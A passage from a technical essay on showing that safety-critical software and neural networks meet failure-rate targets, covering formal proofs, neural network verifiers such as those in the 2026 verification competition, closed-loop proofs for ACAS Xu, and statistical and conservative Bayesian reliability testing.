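The proofs still depended on assumptions outside the model. The invariants had to capture the real hazards, and the track data and the trains' braking figures had to be right. The translator and compiler had to preserve the model's meaning, and the hardware had to execute the result correctly. A proof therefore gives very strong evidence that a design meets its specification, but much weaker evidence that the specification matches what the designers intended.

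Aviation regulators accept evidence from formal analysis. According to Rushby, DO-178C's supplement on formal methods requires the model to be a conservative representation of the software and the analysis to be sound. The analysis may then raise false alarms, but it will not miss errors of the type it is meant to find.

### From rigour to a failure rate

These requirements all concern correctness, but the targets they serve are failure rates, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures. Rushby's preferred answer builds on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood and uses the idea of perfection. Software is perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it operates. This is stronger than correctness, because software can meet its written requirements and still fail if the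 requirements are wrong.

Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can assign a probability to it, and that probability should rise with the rigour of the development. Since perfect software does not fail,

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Industries differ in which factor they rely on. Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and require enough random testing to show that the second is below 10⁻³. If they accepted that good development leaves only a one-in-ten chance of imperfection, tests would need to show only that the second factor is below 10⁻² for the same result. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so the development process alone has to reduce the first to the required 10⁻⁹.

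Rushby doubts that it does. No crash of a passenger aircraft had been attributed to software by 2011 (the two 737 MAX crashes came later), but software with far less than a billion hours of service had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several incidents. Rushby guesses from this record that recent aircraft software fails at around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft makers also test whole systems extensively, which might account for a factor of 10⁻³. That would leave about 10⁻⁴ for the development process, which is useful but five orders of magnitude short of what the convention assumes.

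In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway go further and ask whether anyone knows that the standards work at all. They accept that aviation software has an excellent safety record, but point out that careful developers might produce safe software and also comply with standards, without the standards being the cause. Some participants in a 2014 workshop they organised thought that the best teams would build acceptably safe software even without the standards. Nobody has accurately measured the correlation between compliance and safety either, since versions of the standards change and assessors differ in strictness. On this view, engineers pair Level A with 10⁻⁹ by convention and have not established that the pairing is correct.

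Bloomfield and Rushby use the inference more modestly, combining confidence from development with testing. Without other information, n hours of failure-free operation give only about even odds of another n hours without failure. If assessors are already 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, the same test supports a prediction of roughly 10n hours. This seems to me the most defensible reading of the traditional evidence, though the prediction depends heavily on whether the initial confidence is justified.

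### Where the chain breaks for a learned component

In 2021 two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a joint statement of concerns about machine learning in aviation. It reviews the existing development standards and assesses whether they are compatible with how developers build machine-learning systems. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, its conclusion is that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

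Traceability fails first, because developers can require the compressor's network to "recognise at least 999 of every 1,000 dangerous surges" but cannot link that requirement to particular weights. This also makes innocuity harder to show. In ordinary code, a reviewer looks for unwanted functions among the lines that trace to no requirement. That method does not work for a network, because none of its individual weights can be traced to a requirement.

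Structural coverage is still easy to measure, but it stops being informative. A single unit in the network might compute

output = max(0, 0.8p + 0.3r − 1.1)

where p is the pressure and r is how fast it is rising. The program carries out this calculation for every input, and it does the same for all the other units. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that one test case can therefore give 100 percent coverage. A stricter rule might require tests in which each unit's output is zero and others in which it is positive. A few inputs could satisfy that rule, although a network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of zero and positive outputs. More importantly, a branch in the controller's code corresponds to something in the requirements, such as an invalid sensor signal. A unit that switches from zero to positive has no such meaning, so covering it does not show whether the network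 can recognise a surge in wet gas.

Trials of the Overarching Properties have run into these difficulties. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes a trial on a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The assessors established innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about how well the data represented real use. Another case study concerned a collision-avoidance network trained to imitate a lookup table that engineers had already validated. Because the table defines the right answer, developers can verify the network against it, including by mathematical proof, but most networks that process camera images have no such table.

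Developers usually know that their network makes some mistakes, so the probability of imperfection in Rushby's formula is 1. The guarantee then depends entirely on the second factor, which somebody has to measure or bound in another way.

### When AI writes the code

When an AI model writes conventional software, the difficulty largely disappears from the finished product. If a language model writes the compressor's controller, the result is still a short program with a visible comparison and limit. Engineers can trace it, review it, measure its coverage and prove properties of it. Most compilers are not formally qualified as trustworthy tools, which is one reason DO-178C requires extensive testing of the code they produce. Developers could treat the AI model as aviation already treats those compilers, by not relying on it to be correct and verifying everything it writes.

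Machine-checked proof suits this arrangement because the checker examines a program and its proof in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to meet 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic verifier, 44 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 percent in Lean, where proofs need more explicit steps. Models have improved considerably since then. In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a larger example in which an AI model rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.

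Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that the statistical basis of language models cannot support the firm assurances that safety engineering needs. This is a good reason to check a model's output before trusting it, but the argument is weaker once a sound checker has accepted a proof, because the proof's validity does not depend on how likely the model was to get the program right.

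Shaw's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that going straight from a request in everyday language to running code skips the step of showing that the specification faithfully expresses the need. The zlib theorem illustrates how much a specification can omit, since a program that copied its input without compressing it would satisfy the same property.

Shaw shows how serious the consequences can be with an accident that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described decades ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was required to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The engineers who wrote the rule meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought "controlled variables" meant the valve setting, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.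 A proof would still have shown that the code was correct under the programmers' interpretation of the rule.

AI could make such a mistake harder to catch. If one model interprets the request, writes the specification and proves that the code meets it, a single misreading can pass through every stage, because the stages lack the independence that the standards require. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking the specification against simpler safety properties before anyone writes code. Rushby reports that the avionics company Rockwell Collins found this useful for software requirements. For the reactor, engineers would state that the temperature must stay below a limit and test that rule against a model of the reaction. The misunderstanding would show up when the catalyst valve in the model was open. Somebody who knows the plant still has to supply the limit and confirm that the model behaves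 like the real reactor.

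## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

A neural network's weights define exactly what it computes, even though nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Engineers can therefore prove things about a trained network without knowing how training produced it. A program called a verifier takes the network and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated range. Such a proof could in principle support a claim of a much lower failure rate than tests can.

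A property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

### Bounding the output of a three-neuron network

Suppose the compressor has a bleed valve that lets off gas when the pressure is a little high, and a tiny network decides how far to open it. The input x is the pressure's deviation from normal, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons, a and b, and an output neuron y that gives the valve opening as a fraction:

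a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = a − b

The vent pipe cannot take the flow from a valve that is more than 60 percent open, so the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The proof is difficult because the function max(0, …), known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, bends at zero: it is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so b also lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible a minus the smallest possible b is 1, so these interval bounds prove only that y ≤ 1. This bound is true but loose because it combines a = 1 with b = 0, while a reaches 1 only when x = 1, where b is also 1.

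Linear relaxation keeps track of how a and b both depend on x. The verifier replaces each bent function with straight lines that lie entirely above or below it. Over this range, a is never above (x + 1)/2, and b is never below (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75

This is closer, but still not enough. The verifier could have drawn the line under b with any slope from 0 to 1, but the best limit any of these slopes gives is 0.75.

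Case-splitting removes a bend. If x is negative, a and b are both 0, so y is 0. If x is zero or more, a equals x and b is at least (2x − 1)/2, so y is at most x − (2x − 1)/2, which is 0.5. The property holds in both cases, so it is proved.

| Method | Proved upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 0.5 |
| True maximum | 0.5 |

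Branch-and-bound repeats this procedure on networks with thousands of neurons. The verifier computes a quick bound, and if that is too loose, it splits one neuron into its two cases and bounds each. It discards every case in which the property holds and splits the rest again. A network with n ReLU neurons could need 2ⁿ cases, but one split often determines which case other neurons are in, as assuming negative x did for b.

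### The collision-avoidance networks of 2017

The first well-known success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second or so, it advises the aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of over 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory. So they trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs, which describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and gives each of the five advisories a score. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

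Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a wrong advisory somewhere between the tested points. Verifiers at the time could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting all 300 neurons in a network would produce about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases, but splitting a tenth of them was often enough to settle the rest.

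They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
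| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | none given |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable, and the mistake was in the property. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. A verifier can therefore help validate requirements, but only if someone who knows what the aircraft should do examines the counterexamples.

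Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Every known algorithm for problems this hard can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. This is a worst-case result, and verifiers have since become far faster on the cases people care about.

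### What verifiers could settle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares 13 verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The ACAS Xu networks and properties now make up 186 of these problems. Three verifiers settled all 186, including the ones on which Reluplex had timed out, within the limit of about two minutes per problem and usually in a few seconds.

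The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. That figure counts definite answers, not safe networks. In 1,982 cases the verifier proved the property, and in 1,182 it found a counterexample. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
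|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

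The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them easier to prove. The transformers are tiny, but they contain several curved functions that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also leaves out easy problems, so 123 out of 200 understates how often verification succeeds on such networks. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) described the available methods as limited by either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that may vary, and the 2026 results still broadly fit this description.

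An ordinary engineering team should also expect a lower success rate than the winner's, because competitors tune their settings to the benchmarks, a practice the organisers want to reduce. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier meant to show what non-experts could achieve, settled 1,551 problems, or 46 percent.

A verifier is a program and can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the gap, and the benchmark has too few known counterexamples to expose false proofs. They eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Developers would then need to trust only the checker, as with AI-written code. This might matter soon, because the second-placed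 verifier, Vibecheck, was largely written by an AI model over two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers model the network with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the computer on an aircraft rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, so the function it computes differs slightly from the one in the proof. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 and rounds it to 10⁸, whereas (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same weights.

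The verifier's own calculations have the same weakness. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because calculating with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They say these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee that the proofs are sound.

Rounding also makes it hard to tell which verifier is right when two disagree. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so the organisers might have to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers checked it by running the network in one fixed version of the software, so borderline results still depended on the choice of software.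 If the output missed the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the organisers did not penalise the tool, but they did not let the result overturn another tool's proof.

Engineers can deal with much of this by proving a stricter limit than they need. The bleed valve's proved limit is 0.5 and the required limit is 0.6, a margin too large for rounding in three neurons to use up. In a deep network, engineers would have to bound how rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. At least one verifier, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but that alone does not cover a different chip on the aircraft. The Paris Métro proofs also depended on the hardware.

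### Proofs about a network in a control loop

Whether two aircraft miss each other depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them, so it is not enough to prove that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Clavière and colleagues therefore combined the ACAS Xu networks with equations for the motion of the two aircraft, and set out to prove that the intruder never comes within 500 feet.

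The method follows sets of situations instead of single flights. It starts with a small range of positions and headings at which the sensors might first detect the intruder, 8,000 feet away. It bounds the network's scores over that range to find every advisory that could result. For each advisory, it bounds where the aircraft could be at any moment during the next second. It then repeats the process with the new ranges and the network for the last advisory, until the intruder has left sensor range or 20 seconds have passed. If none of the ranges touches the 500-foot circle, no collision is possible from that starting range.

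Each range contains every situation that could arise and some impossible ones. The impossible situations accumulate from step to step, so a range may touch the circle even though no real flight would. The analysis is then inconclusive, and the engineers have to split the starting range into smaller pieces and try again.

This may be why the standard test problems are so narrow. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools analysed 12 control systems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed while the car ahead suddenly slows down. The tools have to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, and each car's starting speed may vary by only 0.2 metres per second. Another uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It assumes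 that the other aircraft holds a steady course, and the model must also specify how the pilot will respond to each advisory.

The result is a guarantee about the model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out the condition for applying it to a real system: every assumption behind the proof has to be true of that system and its surroundings. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checking. Papers often described their assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely, and rarely stated those about neural networks at all. The ACAS Xu study is unusually explicit, which makes it possible to list what its guarantee would depend on:

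| Subject | Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The sensors detect the intruder at 8,000 feet, at the same altitude | Late detection, or an intruder that is climbing |
| Own aircraft | It flies at a constant 700 feet per second and starts each turn instantly | A slow response or a gust |
| Intruder | It flies straight at a constant 600 feet per second | A turn, perhaps to avoid the collision |
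| Sensing | The network receives the true positions, headings and speeds | Radar error |
| Timing | A new advisory takes effect every second | An overloaded computer |

The tools can add their own assumptions. For example, immrax, one of the four tools in the competition, cannot yet model a controller that acts at intervals, so it analyses the network as if it responded continuously. Its proofs therefore apply to a slightly different system from the one in the problem.

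These assumptions determine what failure rate a proof can support. If the proof is sound and the system can fail only when an assumption is false, then

P(failure) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

Suppose one intruder in 100 turns during an encounter. The proof then supports a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻² at best, even though it is mathematically certain. The system may well avoid most turning aircraft too, but the proof gives no evidence of that. To claim 10⁻⁵, engineers would have to extend the model to cover turning intruders, or show from flight records that such turns are much rarer. The proof is still progress, because engineers know far more about how aircraft turn than about how a network's weights behave. Guaranteed safe AI, a set of proposals for general-purpose systems, would depend on a model of the world in the same way.

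### The specification problem

The bleed valve's requirement is a formula: for every x between −1 and 1, y ≤ 0.6. A similar formula for "recognise every pedestrian" would require the network to report a pedestrian for every image that shows one, but nobody can write "shows a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. If engineers could, they would program it directly and would not need the network.

Bensalem and colleagues quote a slogan used by developers, "data is the new specification", but examples define the right answer only for the inputs they include. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties usually have no mathematical form.

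One way to avoid this problem is to state the requirement for the whole system, as Clavière and colleagues did. "The aircraft stay 500 feet apart" is easy to write down and doesn't require defining the correct advisory for every situation. This works for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A network that takes camera images as input would also need a model of what the camera shows in each situation.

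The most common substitute is local robustness. Researchers take an image that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every nearly identical image. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had to keep their answer when every pixel changed by up to 1/255 of the full brightness range. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by much more than that. The workshop participants similarly argued that rain, fog and deliberate changes to a scene are more realistic threats than small changes to individual pixels.

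Proving that a network is robust around known images also does not show that it will classify new ones correctly. The two transformers classified only 60 and 62 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the error rates of such networks in the competition were still above the one failure in 100 demands that SIL 2 allows. One classified 84 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that it stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 for 66 percent. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57 percent correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35 percent. The benchmarks are hard, however, and the networks are small.

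Researchers have also tried to describe changes in physical terms. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves. The winning verifier proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and refuted six. However, the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates 0.00025 degrees, far less than a vehicle's vibration would move it.

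A more ambitious approach connects the network to a second one that generates its input images. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a car at that distance. The network under test estimates the distance from the image. Engineers can write the requirement as a formula because the estimate has to match the distance given to the generator. The verifier also has to consider only five varying numbers instead of thousands of pixels. With images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, the winner proved 8 of the 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one unsettled. In a similar benchmark, where the generator slants handwritten digits, the winner proved 64 of 72 properties and refuted the rest.

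This goes further than local robustness, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a car with a mattress on the roof, the proof doesn't cover such cars. A refutation doesn't necessarily show a fault in the network either, since the generator may have drawn the car at the wrong distance. Engineers need real-world data to determine whether the generated images adequately represent what a real camera sees.

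The same problem arises with language. In the safeNLP benchmark, small networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark represents each rewording of a sentence as a point with 30 coordinates and takes the smallest box that contains all the points. A property holds if the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. Some of those refutations may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any actual sentence. The proofs also don't cover rewordings that lie outside the box, which a user can always find.

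Bensalem and colleagues conclude that the achievable goal is a statistical guarantee, which bounds how often the network is wrong by sampling its inputs.

### Deriving a behavioural model from the network

A proof covers only the property that somebody thought to state. In the bleed-valve example, the three formulas show that the valve stays shut at or below normal pressure, opens as the pressure rises, reaches half open at x = 0.5, then closes again and is fully shut at the highest pressure. That may be a serious mistake, and the proof that y never exceeds 0.6 does not reveal it. A behavioural model describes the network's whole behaviour, so an engineer reading it would notice the problem immediately.

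For larger networks, researchers can try to construct such a model and then prove that the network follows it. One benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The researchers divided the range of inputs into regions and approximated the network in each region with a linear formula and a margin of error. Verification tools then checked whether the network stayed within the margin. Nine tools settled all 60 checks, finding that the network stayed within the margin in 59 and left it in one. Engineers could use the confirmed formulas in place of the network in later analyses.

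The network takes only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for a built-in image generator. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives a manageable 10,000 regions. Doing the same for a camera image with thousands of pixels would give more regions than any computer could list, so the method depends on the generator and on the assumption that its images are realistic.

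Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to prove lower bounds on the accuracy, across all possible inputs, of small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running a network on every input would give its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. If researchers know that the network works by attending to the largest number and copying it, they can bound each step from the weights and avoid checking most inputs.

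The paper tested 102 versions of the proof on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter lower limits on accuracy. The main obstacle was that real weights never match a neat explanation exactly, and the proof has to assume that every small discrepancy does as much harm as it can. These worst cases add up over successive steps until the proved limit is far below the network's actual accuracy.

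A bound on accuracy over all inputs is closer to a failure rate than local robustness is, because it covers more than the inputs near known examples. Engineers would still have to weight the inputs by the operational profile to turn the bound into a failure rate. The demonstration also relied on a task whose right answer can be defined in one line, and on networks small enough for people to understand almost completely.

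## Statistical testing before deployment

Engineers can measure how often a network is wrong without writing a formula for the right answer or understanding the weights. They draw test cases at random from the operational profile, judge each output, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The method is the same for conventional programs, and it works well for modest targets. But demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing, and demonstrating 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes more than any developer could carry out.

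### What failure-free testing proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

If the failure rate λ is 3/n per hour, the chance of no failure in n hours is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, and it is lower for higher rates. Engineers who see no failure in n hours can therefore take 3/n as a 95 percent upper limit on the rate. The same limit applies to the probability of failure per demand after n independent demands without a failure.

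| Target | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻³ per demand (the compressor's shutdown) | 600 demands | depends on the test rig |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand (edge of SIL 4) | 30,000 demands | depends on the test rig |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (major, in aviation) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (hazardous) | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic) | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

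Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the testing in the last row would take more than three centuries. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need over 50% more testing to get back to the original limit.

The compressor's shutdown is much easier to test. Real demands come once every two years, but a rig that simulates an overpressure every five minutes could produce 600 demands in about two days. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends tests of this kind for software at SIL 4, although its guidance also notes that extremely low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way.

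Bloomfield and Rushby think direct testing might be feasible for targets around 10⁻³, but only under demanding conditions. Testers must sample the operational profile accurately, which they will not do by using the system "randomly". The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the judgment of each output must be correct. For an image network, that judgment usually comes from human labellers. If they mislabel one picture in 1,000, the test cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁵, because most recorded failures could be labelling mistakes and some real failures could go unnoticed.

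### The arguments of 1993

Two papers from 1993 examined ways around these numbers for conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began with reliability growth models, in which testers repair each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 at the first stage of repair to about 0.0008 at the sixth. If that trend continued and the program ran ten times a second in an aircraft, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to get the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight down to the required 10⁻⁹. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to find.

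Faster testing helps only systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Developers also usually give slower systems more work per input, which lengthens each test.

Engineers can't avoid this problem by running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs, either. The rate at which the programs fail together must still be below the target, and measuring it takes just as long. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate the joint failure rate at around 10⁻¹⁰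 per hour, which is a thousand times too low.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining bugs rarely cause failures and fixing each one improves reliability less. In the command and control system the paper analyses, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long period without failures. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight, and test results from the old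 network are then weak evidence about the new one.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free test is worth to somebody with no other information. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least t more is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. The calculation allows an assessor to start from a stronger belief, but the result then depends mostly on that belief. In their example, an assessor who needs even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe from the start that the system will run for a million hours without failure.

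Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a developer's track record could justify believing that new software is extremely reliable. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 percent takes 18 successes, and all 18 products would have to resemble the new one. They concluded that nobody could validate complex software to such high reliability, and that designers should try to avoid depending on it. For example, under British nuclear industry guidelines, nobody could assume that safety software had a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so plants needed separate, redundant protection.

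### Adding confidence from the design

Twenty years later, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed how to combine testing with the idea that careful development may leave no dangerous faults at all. Let P be the assessors' confidence, before testing, that a system has none. If it does have faults, it fails with some unknown probability q on each demand. After n demands without failure, the probability of surviving m more is

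R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The denominator is the probability of passing the test, and the numerator is the probability of passing the test and then surviving the further m demands. In both cases, the system may succeed because it has no faults or because its faults did not cause a failure.

Nobody knows q, so the assessors use whichever value gives the lowest R. This worst value is neither large nor tiny, because a faulty system with a large q would almost certainly have failed the test, and one with a tiny q will probably survive anyway. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the uncertainty over many values of q never gives a lower R than this single value, so the assessors only have to justify P. The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako,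 2025) has since derived worst cases of this kind for whole collections of starting assumptions.

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that a test of n hours supports about 10n more can be checked with this formula. Set P to 0.95 and m to 10n, and write x for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that a faulty system passes the test:

R = (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The lowest value comes at x ≈ 0.78, where R is 0.953/0.989, or 96.4 percent. The same calculation for other periods gives:

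| Further operation | With no prior information | With 95% prior confidence, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50% | 98.7% |
| 10n | 9% | 96.4% |
| 100n | 1% | 95.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 95% |

The rule holds, but the factor of ten is not a threshold. It comes almost entirely from the evidence about the design, and the testing contributes little. Before the test, the assessors were already 95 percent confident that the system would never fail. The test raised their confidence that it would not fail in the next 10n hours to 96.4 percent.

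The test is still useful. Strigini and Povyakalo consider aviation software that assessors are 90 percent sure has no catastrophic faults. That confidence alone might satisfy the rule that a catastrophe should not be expected in the life of the fleet. But if the software does have such faults, it could fail on one flight in 100. Passing a modest test would make so high a failure rate very unlikely.

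Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned the calculation round and asked how much prior confidence assessors need in order to be 95 percent sure of no failure:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 7% |

Assessors who are 50 percent confident in the design can therefore predict only a fifth as much operation as they have already seen.

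It is less clear how anyone would establish a figure like 93 percent. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of earlier products from the same process, or the known share of faults that each verification step catches. Both require certainty that some past product had no faults, which nobody has, although the method can be adapted to products whose failure probability was close to zero. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed asking aircraft certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of DO-178C objectives might ever fail because of a flaw those objectives target. Bishop and colleagues give two examples of why caution is needed: the early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both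 systems had been through expensive development and verification.

### Extending the prediction year by year

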